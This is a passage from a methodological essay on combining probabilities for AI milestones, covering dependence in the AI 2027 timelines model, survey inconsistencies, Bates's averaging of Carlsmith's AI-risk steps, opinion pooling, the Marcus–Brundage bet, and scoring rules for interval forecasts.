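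The total for these six gaps is also likely to exceed the sum of their medians, which for Lifland is 24.5 months. Each simulated future has a mirror image in which a gap of three times its median becomes a third of its median. Those two gaps average more than the median, so at least one future in each pair has a total no smaller than the sum of the medians.

After adding the gaps, the model converts months of work at the 2024 pace into calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. This creates further dependence between the milestone dates, since a faster pace shortens every remaining gap.

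### Revisions to the model

In April 2025, the model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He revised the model in May after feedback from Peter Johnson, and the median moved to March 2030, with an 80% date range from February 2026 to 2095. The largest change, eight months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. None of the seven changes he listed concerned the correlation between the gaps.

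In December 2025, the forecast's authors disclosed a bug in the code that exaggerated the speedup from AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. In their example, the speed halfway to that milestone should have been 1.87 times the starting reference pace, but the code gave 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months, roughly as much as the largest deliberate change in May.

Critics also objected that the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores didn't feed into the simulation. The curve reached a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026, but Lifland entered his own 80% date range, from September 2025 to the start of 2031. He was entitled to use his judgment, but a reader could easily have mistaken the first stage for an extrapolation from data.

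The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model with one that estimates the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed for an automated coder. AI meets this definition if the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the compute threshold was originally set from METR's time horizons, although it is unclear what time horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and one based on revenue, and their forecasts became slightly earlier.

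Dependence between stages still matters after coding is automated. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he sees the time until full coding automation and the time from there to superintelligence as closely correlated. If automation comes within a year, it must have needed relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress, which suggests that the next stage needs less too.

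If this argument is right, the two stages are more likely to both be fast, or both be slow, than multiplying their separate chances would suggest.

### Two dates that are hard to reconcile

The *AI 2027* gaps can't be negative, so the model never puts a harder milestone before an easier one. Forecasts from separately asked questions can put them in the wrong order. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the field since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, describes the newest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited had responded.

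The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. The survey paper says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues report a gap of 69 years in the previous round, between 2047 and 2116, and say that wording alone can shift estimates for a single definition by 10 to 15 years.

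If an occupation is simply a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The occupation milestone then can't come after the task milestone, so its median can't be later unless the medians are ambiguous. One person could hold both medians, 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, only if she gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and no chance of arriving between then and 2098. Even a 1% chance of either milestone arriving in those 56 years would make her forecasts contradict each other.

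Combining many people's answers can't explain the reversal if the same people answered both questions. If each person gave the occupations milestone at least as high a probability as the tasks milestone in every year, the average probability for occupations would also be at least as high. If different people answered the two questions, the reversal could appear without any one person holding both views. But two large groups chosen at random from the same researchers would be unlikely to differ by half a century just because they contained different people.

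The definitions allow for more of a gap between the two dates. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and companies could take decades to deploy machines that already work. But according to Portfolio.hu, the question was when every occupation could be automated, which makes a long delay much harder to defend. Some respondents may also have thought that certain occupations need a human being, however well a machine does the tasks. The two dates are therefore not strictly contradictory, but they would be if tasks make up the whole of every occupation, the same people hold both views, and those people give either milestone some chance of arriving between 2042 and 2098.

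Anyone who combines the two answers must first decide whether doing every task implies automating every occupation. If it does, both milestones have arrived once AI can do every task, and the median date for both is 2042. Someone who took the two dates at face value, without that link, would put the median for both at 2098 or later. A survey could avoid the problem by asking for the date of one milestone and then for any additional wait until the other.

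## What if the interval reflects disagreement, or is treated as a distribution?

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, describes a problem he put to an email list of risk analysts. One quantity is between 0.2 and 0.4, another is between 0.3 and 0.5, and you know nothing else about either. How should you describe their product?

Of the 55 people who replied, about two thirds multiplied the lower ends together and the upper ends together to get [0.06, 0.20]. Almost a third wanted to put a probability distribution over each range instead. Most of them chose a flat one, which makes every value in the range equally likely, and would have used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from both ranges and multiplies each pair.

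If the two quantities are the probabilities of two AI milestones, both groups assume that the milestones are independent, because both multiply the probabilities. The second group also assumes something about the errors in the two probabilities.

### What a distribution adds to an interval

With flat distributions, the product averages 0.12 and has only about a 1% chance of falling in the top tenth of its range, above 0.186. Nothing in the problem supports treating such high values as unlikely. As Ferson points out, the product could be exactly 0.20, the maximum.

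The chance is low partly because the distributions are flat and partly because the two values are drawn independently, so a high first value doesn't make a high second value more likely. If the second value were high exactly when the first was, each distribution would still be flat, but the chance of landing in the top tenth would be about 8%. Ferson notes that most simulation software assumed independence by default.

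A flat distribution isn't neutral either. The forecaster's interval of [0.5, 0.8] for A corresponds to odds between 1 to 1 and 4 to 1. Her median is 0.65 if she spreads her belief evenly over the probabilities, but 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.71, if she spreads it evenly over the odds.

The assumption about errors matters more when there are more milestones. For the earlier ten independent milestones at [0.6, 0.8], the joint interval is [0.006, 0.107]. If each value has a flat distribution and the errors are independent, 95% of the probability lies between about 0.016 and 0.046, a narrower range because high values partly offset low ones. But a forecaster who is too pessimistic about one milestone may be too pessimistic about all ten for the same reason. If all ten values shared the same error, there would be about a one in three chance of a result above 0.046.

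Ferson accepts that a flat distribution may be reasonable for representing a single unknown number, but he objects that it makes a risk analyst overconfident about extreme results. Knowing the exact distributions doesn't solve the problem if the dependence between the quantities is unknown. In another of his examples, two quantities have known distributions with medians of 2 and 5, and the analyst wants the chance that their product exceeds 14. It is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but anywhere from 0 to 25% if their dependence is unknown. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 doesn't recover that whole range, since correlation captures only one kind of dependence.

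A forecaster who really does find some values more likely than others can use a distribution, and to price a bet on both milestones she needs only the average product. Write $p$ and $q$ for the uncertain probabilities of A and B. If the milestones are independent once $p$ and $q$ are known, the price is

$$E[pq]=E[p]\,E[q]+\mathrm{Cov}(p,q),$$

where $E$ is the average and the covariance is positive when high values of $p$ tend to go with high values of $q$. With flat distributions over her intervals for A and B, the price is 0.325 if the errors are independent and 0.335 if they move together perfectly. The covariance is small here because her intervals are fairly narrow. It can be much larger when the spread comes from people who disagree.

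### Mixing the answers of 42 people

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a 2022 forecasting contest, applied a simulation like this to survey answers. The survey adapted Joe Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that can plan and act strategically.
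2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways.
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The contest question was about the risk once such AI exists, so Bates left out the first step and added one to exclude deliberate misuse, keeping the total at six.

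Forty-two people answered. For each of the six steps, a computer program picked one of the 42 at random and used that person's answer. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's best single estimate was 1.6%, whereas multiplying a typical answer for each step gave 18.7%. Bates's explanation was that later steps can't offset a very low answer at one step, because no probability can exceed 100%.

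But most of the difference comes from the way Bates averaged. A reader commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed out that sampling isn't needed to find the ordinary average of the products. When a program draws every answer independently, the average product is simply the product of the averages. Bates did that calculation and got 9.74%, very close to the simulation's ordinary average of about 9.6%. (Some respondents had skipped questions, which accounts for the small difference.)

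The figures of 18.7% and 1.6% both use the geometric mean of odds, which for $n$ forecasts is the $n$th root of the product of their odds. This mean gives a lot of weight to answers near 0 or 100%, so averaging each step first gives extra weight to answers near 100%, while averaging the final products gives it to the many products near zero.

The ordinary average of the probabilities gives the fair price for a bet. One reader gave the example of a ticket that pays 1 if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 98% or 2% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. The chance of winning is then either 49% or 1%, so a fair price is 0.25. The geometric mean of odds would give 0.09. Another reader replied that the geometric mean has done well in large tests of combining people's forecasts. That is some reason to use it on forecasts that people actually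 made, but most of Bates's 5,000 products combine answers from several people and may match nobody's view.

The method can also produce a low figure without any survey. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader multiplied six numbers drawn at random between 10% and 90%. The average product is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. But if six independent steps each have a probability between 10% and 90%, their joint probability can be anywhere from one in a million to 53%.

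### Optimists who stay optimistic

Readers also objected that someone who gives a low answer at one step probably gives low answers at others. One reader imagined two respondents, one who answers 10% for each of the six steps and one who answers 99%. Multiplying the six answers gives one in a million for the first respondent and 94% for the second. If you trust them equally, the average is 47%.

Picking each step's answer at random from one person or the other gives 64 equally likely combinations. Only one uses the second person's answer at every step. All the others contain at least one 10%, so their products are below 10%, and 57 of the 64 are below 1%. The average falls to 2.6%. Random mixing nearly eliminates the second person's view, even though she gave half of the answers.

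Bates agreed that this was the strongest objection to the method, and replied with evidence from the survey. The answers were more correlated than chance would predict, but mostly in the question about how hard it is to make AI safe. Merging some of the steps, which removes the correlation between them, left low results somewhat less common but still frequent. Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers without mixing people:

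| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates concluded that the correlation might be lowering the result by about half, which seemed tolerable when the estimates differed by factors of ten or more. That reasonably defends the claim that low results are common, but it doesn't help someone who wants to bet, because keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary average.

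Low answers were also clustered by respondent. Bates counted five people with exactly one answer below 10%, two with two such answers, two with three and one with four. If those 19 low answers had fallen at random among roughly 250, only about one survey in four would include anyone with three or more, but this survey included three such people. Bates saw some evidence of shared optimism, but not enough to change the conclusion.

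Bates's claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3% has a separate problem. A reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* compared two respondents who both answer 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss. The other thinks the problem is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, but can't tell which. They disagree about how many possible worlds are low-risk, but the simulation treats their answers as identical. The spread of the 5,000 products therefore shows how much respondents differ, not how much risk varies across possible worlds.

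### Averaging first or multiplying first

An example with two forecasters shows why the order matters. An optimist gives milestones A and B a probability of 0.9 each, and a pessimist gives each 0.1. Both think the milestones are independent, so the optimist puts the probability of reaching both at 0.81 and the pessimist puts it at 0.01.

Averaging their answers for each milestone and then multiplying the averages gives $0.5\times 0.5=0.25$, while multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the products gives $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance between their answers for A and their answers for B. With five such milestones, the two methods give 0.03 and 0.30.

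Both forecasters give "exactly one" a probability of $2\times 0.9\times 0.1=0.18$. Averaging their probabilities first raises this to 0.50, which neither would accept.

| Method | Both arrive | Exactly one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Average for each milestone, then multiply | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Each forecaster multiplies, then average | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Range for each milestone, then multiply | [0.01, 0.81] | [0.18, 0.82] |
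| Each forecaster multiplies, then take the range | [0.01, 0.81] | 0.18 |

Keeping the full range avoids the problem for "both", where the order makes no difference. It doesn't avoid it for "exactly one". The separate ranges are [0.1, 0.9] for A and [0.1, 0.9] for B, and they allow a person who gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. That person would give "exactly one" a probability of 0.82, but no such person took part. (The linked urns had the same feature, since only two pairs of probabilities were possible there.)

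Even for "both", the two orders give the same range only because the same forecaster gave both high answers. Suppose instead that one forecaster gave A 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other gave A 0.1 and B 0.9. The separate ranges would be the same as before, and multiplying them would still give [0.01, 0.81]. But each forecaster would now give "both" a probability of 0.09, so they would agree on it completely.

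Someone who thinks that one of the two original forecasters is right about both milestones, but has no idea which, should use 0.41. If A arrives, the optimist is probably right, and the chance of B rises from 0.50 to 0.82. Using 0.25 is appropriate if being right about A is no indication of being right about B, for example because the milestones depend on unrelated facts. Forecasters often base their answers for both AI milestones on the same view of the pace of progress, so I expect 0.41 to be closer in most cases.

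This also affects the chance of about 0.12 from multiplying three survey medians for OpenAI's risk ratings. If respondents who expected one rating to rise also tended to expect the others to rise, then multiplying each respondent's three probabilities and averaging the results could give a figure well above 0.12. The published medians don't show whether respondents' answers were related in this way.

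### What happens to independence when a group pools its opinions

Philosophers and statisticians have studied how to turn several people's probabilities into one opinion for the group, which they call opinion pooling. Weighted averaging, or linear pooling, is the best-known method. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a theorem about it that follows from work by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner in 1983. Consider a pooling rule with two properties:

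- The group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- If every member thinks two events are independent, so does the group.

When there are at least three mutually exclusive outcomes, the only rule with both properties is to adopt one member's opinions and ignore everyone else's. This applies even to two milestones, because they have four possible outcomes.

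Averaging the optimist's and the pessimist's figures for "both" has the first property but not the second, because the result is 0.41 instead of 0.25. Averaging the figures for each milestone and then multiplying keeps A and B independent but lacks the first property, so it can turn an agreed 0.18 into 0.50.

A group can avoid this choice by keeping a set of distributions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that independence is preserved if the set contains only the members' own opinions, because under each one the probability of A and B together is still the product of their separate probabilities. Many theorists also want the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Independence can then fail because, as in Jeffrey's example, A and B may be dependent under an average of two distributions even if they are independent under each. The group's opinions still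 have the weaker property of epistemic independence, since the interval for B is [0.1, 0.9] both before and after anyone learns about A.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, count this against convexity, arguing that people often judge things to be independent, and can do so reliably, so a theory should be able to represent those judgements. Isaac Levi defended convexity by arguing that an average of two opinions is a possible way to settle the disagreement, and a group shouldn't rule it out before investigating. The dispute doesn't affect a joint interval, because adding averages doesn't change its bounds.

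Averaging also gives different results depending on whether it happens before or after learning. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist learn that A has arrived. Neither changes their forecast for B, since both think the milestones are independent, so the average for B is still 0.50. But if they had averaged their joint forecasts for A and B before updating on A, the result would be 0.82. With a convex set, both orders give [0.1, 0.9] for B. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the order doesn't matter for convex sets in general, as long as everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence supports each possibility.

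Geometric pooling also gives the same result in either order, but the result depends on how finely you divide the question. For each outcome, it takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. It gives "both" a probability of 0.25 when applied to all four outcomes of A and B, but 0.17 when applied to just "both" and "not both", where it is the same as the geometric mean of odds.

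The economist Robert Nau objected that pooling opinions into a set can only widen the range as more people join, so that it reflects the least informative opinions. One respondent who says 1% lowers the bottom of the range to 1%, even if a hundred others say 50%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the purpose is to find common ground, and that larger groups have less of it. They think a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, which averaging opinions does not do.

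This reply works if the group is about to start a joint investigation, but it is less useful to someone who needs to combine 42 survey answers into one number today. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) that no single method suits every occasion and that the choice should depend on what the pooled opinion is for.

### What to record in a survey

Anyone who collects forecasts of several milestones should record which answers came from the same person. The optimist and the pessimist produced one answer of 0.9 and one of 0.1 for each milestone. Without knowing who gave which, a reader can't tell whether the average chance of both milestones is 0.41 or 0.09. Publishing each person's answers in one row, under an anonymous number, would show this. Asking each person for the chance that both milestones happen would help even more, since it would also show whether that person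 thinks they are independent.

A survey should also distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which two groups put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.25. He recommends also asking experts how certain they are that an event will happen and how certain they are that it won't, and treating the remainder as ignorance. An expert who says 0.25 might be 25% certain that the event will happen and 75% certain that it won't, in which case her interval is a single point. Or she might be 0.1% certain that it will and 0.3% certain that it won't, which leaves 99.6% as ignorance and gives an interval of about [0.001, 0.997].

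The range between the two groups' answers could therefore be much narrower than the uncertainty of someone in either group. If each person gives an interval, Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest combining all the individual sets and adding the averages between them. For any one event, the group's interval then runs from the lowest floor to the highest ceiling. For a conjunction, the floors and ceilings must come from each person's own joint interval, so the survey still needs to keep each person's answers together.

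## Can a wide joint interval guide a decision, and can it be scored?

On 30 December 2024, two people with opposite expectations of AI published a bet on ten milestones at once. Gary Marcus is a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027:

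| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write engaging biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

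If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. The systems can be tailored to a task to some degree, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks, but ten completely separate systems are not allowed. The proof task is itself a conjunction, because the AI must get all 20 papers right. If the papers were independent, a system would need a success rate of almost 97% on each to have an even chance of passing.

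If Brundage's chance of winning is $p$, his expected gain in dollars is

$$2{,}000\,p-20{,}000\,(1-p)=22{,}000\,p-20{,}000.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Both men pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides who picks the charities. The break-even point is the same as long as Brundage puts equal value on each dollar that moves from one man's choice to the other's.

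If we read the bounds as betting rates, Brundage's lower probability is at least about 0.91. Marcus's acceptance of the bet shows only that his upper probability is at most about 0.91, and both men advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The judges haven't ruled yet. In *25 Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In December 2025, he wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that this forecast had proved correct and that perhaps no system had solved any. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed that no system had solved more than four, but thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Both assessments predate 2026 models.

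Other forecasters favored Marcus. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. By October 2025, the figure in Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* was 14.5%. At that probability, Brundage's expected loss on the bet is about $16,800.

### At least eight of ten

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives each task an interval of [0.7, 0.9], which is generous for the Nobel-caliber discovery.

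If the tasks are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of at least eight is

$$\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{10-j}.$$

This is 0.38 when $p$ is 0.7 and 0.93 when it is 0.9. As with "at least two of three", the lowest and highest figures for each task give the ends of the joint interval, [0.38, 0.93].

When the dependence is unknown, she can find bounds by counting failures. Brundage loses only if at least three tasks fail, so every losing future contains at least three failures. The average number of failures is therefore at least three times the chance that he loses. Similarly, every winning future contains at least eight successes, so the average number of successes is at least eight times the chance that he wins. For $n$ tasks with intervals $[L_i,U_i]$ and a target of $k$, the same reasoning gives

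$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\sum_i(1-L_i)}{n-k+1}\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{at least }k)\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\sum_i U_i}{k}\Big).$$

These bounds are the tightest possible when all the intervals are the same. Here they give [0, 1].

Both ends of the joint interval are possible. One committee member gives every task 0.7 and thinks exactly three will fail, without knowing which three, so Brundage is certain to lose. Another gives every task 0.8 and thinks exactly two will fail, so he is certain to win. The forecaster would need a floor of about 0.97 for every task to guarantee him a 10/11 chance of winning whatever the dependence between tasks. If the tasks were independent, a floor of 0.89 would be enough.

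When the tasks differ in difficulty, she can often lower the ceiling. Even if AI does the seven easiest tasks, Brundage needs one of the three hardest, so his chance of winning can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the book, the screenplay and the discovery each have a probability of at most 0.1, the ceiling is 0.3, however likely the rest are. One commenter on the bet thought these three tasks went well beyond general intelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

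Counting also gives a quick check on published forecasts. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* showed a 99% chance for the novel task before 2030, 99% for the film task and 90% for the proof task. The chance that all three happen is therefore at least 88%, and so is the chance that more than two of Marcus's tasks happen by then. The site's figure was 96%, which is consistent. These forecasts allow two more years than the bet, and they leave out the book and the screenplay.

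### Shared progress can help or hurt

A common factor raises the chance that every milestone on a list arrives, but it can raise or lower the chance that at least eight of ten do.

Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten tasks has a probability of 0.95 if it is fast and 0.45 if it is slow, or 0.7 overall. The chance of at least eight is 0.99 if progress is fast and 0.03 if it is slow. The overall chance is therefore 0.51, compared with 0.38 if the tasks were independent. If each task instead has a probability of 1.0 under fast progress and 0.8 under slow progress, or 0.9 overall, the chance of at least eight is 1 in the fast case and 0.68 in the slow one. The overall chance is then 0.84, which is less than the 0.93 under independence.

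This is because a common factor spreads out the number of successes without changing the average. If each task has a 0.7 chance of success, the average is seven, one short of the target, so Brundage needs a better-than-average result, and the spread makes that more likely. If each chance is 0.9, the average is nine, and the spread mainly makes it more likely that too many tasks fail.

The result doesn't depend only on whether the average is above the target. If AI were certain to do the seven easier tasks and had a 10% chance at each of the other three, it would do 7.3 tasks on average. Brundage would have a 27% chance of getting at least one of those three if they were independent, but only a 10% chance if they were perfectly dependent. So a forecaster who expects AI milestones to arrive together can't assume that Brundage's chance of winning is at least as high as the independence figure.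 The judges' discretion also links the tasks, because a panel that is strict about invented facts in obituaries may also be strict about them in legal briefs.

### Should she take the bet?

Suppose someone offers the forecaster Brundage's side. At 0.38, her expected loss is about $11,600, and at 0.93, she has an expected gain of about $460. Her committee disagrees about whether to accept, so she needs a rule for choosing under disagreement. Three common ones are:

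- **Worst-case expected value.** For each option, find the lowest expected value that any committee member gives it, then choose the option where this is highest.
- **Maximality.** Reject an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value according to every member.
- **E-admissibility.** Reject an option unless it is the best one, or tied for best, according to at least one member.

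*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) uses the worst-case rule. Levi developed E-admissibility, and Walley favored maximality. E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options, such as taking Brundage's side or not betting.

| How the tasks are related | At least eight | Expected gain from Brundage's side | Worst case | Maximality and E-admissibility |
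|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown dependence | [0, 1] | −$20,000 to $2,000 | Decline | Either |
| Independence | [0.38, 0.93] | −$11,600 to $460 | Decline | Either |
| Perfect dependence | [0.70, 0.90] | −$4,600 to −$200 | Decline | Decline |

Under perfect dependence, either all the tasks with a given probability succeed or none do, so the chance of at least eight can't exceed 0.90. This is just below the break-even point, so every committee member declines. Her intervals for the ten tasks are the same in all three rows, so her committee's disagreement in the second row depends entirely on how she thinks the tasks are related.

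If someone also offers her Marcus's side, her expected gain on it ranges from −$460 to $11,600 under independence. Under the worst-case rule she still declines both sides, because a possible expected loss of $460 is worse than zero. Many people would find this too cautious. With an interval of [0, 1], she would refuse any bet she could lose, at any odds.

Maximality and E-admissibility give different answers if a sponsor adds $100 to whichever side she takes. The expected gains on the two sides then always add up to $200, so at least one side has a positive expected gain according to each member. Declining is therefore not the best option according to any member, and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still permits declining, because neither side beats it according to every member. The worst-case rule requires her to decline, although according to every member she would do better by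 taking one of the sides.

She can avoid this problem by tossing a fair coin to choose her side, which has an expected gain of exactly $100 under every member. Once coin tosses are allowed, all three rules exclude declining.

The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue against imprecise belief itself. Suppose the sponsor offers her the two sides one after the other, each with its $100. Taking both gives her a certain $200. But if she considers each offer separately, maximality and E-admissibility allow her to decline both, which looks irrational. Someone with a single probability for the bet would always take at least one. A defender can reply that a person who knows both offers are coming should compare whole plans, and taking both then beats declining both according to every member. This reply works only if she knows about the second offer before she answers the first.

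A wide interval can also be enough to decide whether to take a bet, if the whole interval is on one side of the break-even probability. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) defined a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three events: low annual revenue at OpenAI, low annual revenue at Anthropic, and a weak quarter for Nvidia's data center business. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one, so the bet favors him if the probability of a crash is above 1/6.

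Suppose a forecaster gave each of the three events a probability of at most 0.1. These probabilities sum to at most 0.3, and a crash requires at least two of the events, so its probability is at most half that sum, or 0.15. She could turn down Remmelt's side of the bet without knowing how the events depend on one another. She could also take the other side with an expected gain of at least $500, even though her interval for a crash runs from 0 to 0.15.

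Whether a wide joint interval can guide a decision depends as much on the odds offered as on the interval's width. Matthew Barnett and a colleague offered an even bet that no more than one of several listed AI events would happen before 2026. In February 2025, the prediction market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8%. A forecaster whose interval for that chance was as wide as [0, 0.45] would still know to bet against them, because the whole interval is below 50%.

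### Checking intervals against outcomes

A loss for Brundage wouldn't show that an interval of [0.38, 0.93] was wrong. A single outcome can contradict an interval only if the forecaster had completely ruled out that outcome, so checking intervals requires many forecasts.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If ten tasks each have the interval [0.7, 0.9], the sums are 7 and 9, so the forecasts are calibrated if seven, eight or nine tasks succeed. A forecaster who always gives [0, 1] is always calibrated, so calibration alone can't measure how useful the intervals are.

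The test also ignores which events happened. Cotra made five predictions for 2026 at about 80% and five at about 20%. If these are widened to [0.7, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.3], the expected number of successes is between 4 and 6. If all five of the easier tasks failed and all five of the harder ones succeeded, the total would be five, and the test would count the forecasts as perfectly calibrated even though every outcome was the less likely one. Checking the two groups separately would catch this.

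Another problem is that dependence between tasks can make correct intervals fail the test. Suppose the true probability of each of the ten tasks is 0.8, well inside [0.7, 0.9]. If the tasks are independent, between seven and nine succeed about 77% of the time. If they are perfectly dependent, either all ten succeed or none do, so the forecasts always fail. A bad result for one year's batch of AI milestones may therefore be weak evidence against the forecaster.

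### Rewarding an honest interval

A scoring rule for single probabilities can reward honesty. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.65 gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting 0.65. A rule is called strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score.

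Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. A small case shows the difficulty. Suppose single numbers get the ordinary Brier penalty and someone wants to score the forecaster's interval for milestone A, [0.5, 0.8], in one of these ways:

| Penalty for [0.5, 0.8] | If A arrives | If A fails |
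|---|---|---|
| Average of the penalties at 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.445 |
| Penalty at the midpoint, 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| Penalty at whichever end is closer to the outcome | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With the first method, she would do better by reporting 0.65, whatever the outcome, so she has no reason to report an interval. With the second, the interval and its midpoint always get the same penalty, so she has no reason to report the width honestly. With the third, someone who believes exactly 0.65 does better by reporting [0.5, 0.8], and better still by reporting [0, 1], which is never penalized. Any other pair of penalties has one of the same three problems.

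In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that James Joyce can't keep both of his views, that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. This conclusion depends on measuring accuracy with a single number. An interval may still be the right response to thin evidence even if no penalty can make every forecaster report her interval honestly.

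One older approach avoids the problem by converting intervals to single numbers. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) does this for a medical expert system and then applies the Brier score.

The conversion is simple for one event, but for a joint forecast the result depends on whether the conversion comes before or after combining the intervals. If A and B are independent, their joint interval is [0.15, 0.56], which has a midpoint of 0.355, while multiplying the midpoints of the two separate intervals gives 0.325.

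Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster with a set of beliefs has a range of expected scores for each possible report and no rule for weighing them. Singh and colleagues propose that the person who will use the forecast first announce how he settles such conflicts, for instance by averaging or by looking at the worst case. If he commits to one method, the forecaster can tailor her report to it, so he reveals only the probabilities with which he will use each of several methods. Under this randomized rule, the honest report is better than any other.

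This suits a forecaster with one client better than a public website, whose readers settle conflicts in different ways. It also can't reveal everything about a joint forecast, because Singh and colleagues treat two sets of beliefs as equivalent if adding all weighted averages of their members makes them the same. A committee whose members all multiply the probabilities of A and B is therefore equivalent to one that also includes averages of those members, even though A and B may be dependent under those averages.

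Fröhlich and Williamson instead score a forecast by the loss that results when someone uses it to make a particular decision by the worst-case rule. Someone offered Brundage's side of the bet would decline it under either [0.38, 0.93] or [0, 1], so the two intervals get the same score. If she could buy a ticket on "at least eight" for 0.3, she would buy it only under the first interval, and the scores would differ. How useful an interval looks therefore depends on the decision, and Fröhlich and Williamson show that imprecise forecasts may be needed when the forecaster doesn't know the decision in advance.

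They also find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas for single probabilities the best-scoring forecast is also calibrated. Their main model assumes a long series of independent outcomes, with probabilities that vary from one to the next. AI milestones happen once and share causes, so the model fits them only loosely.

### The case for a single number

Forecasting tournaments usually ask for single probabilities, partly because organizers can score them, rank the participants and give more weight to those with the best records. Fine distinctions between probabilities also seem to carry information. Forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament became less accurate when Jeffrey Friedman, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rounded them to coarser categories.

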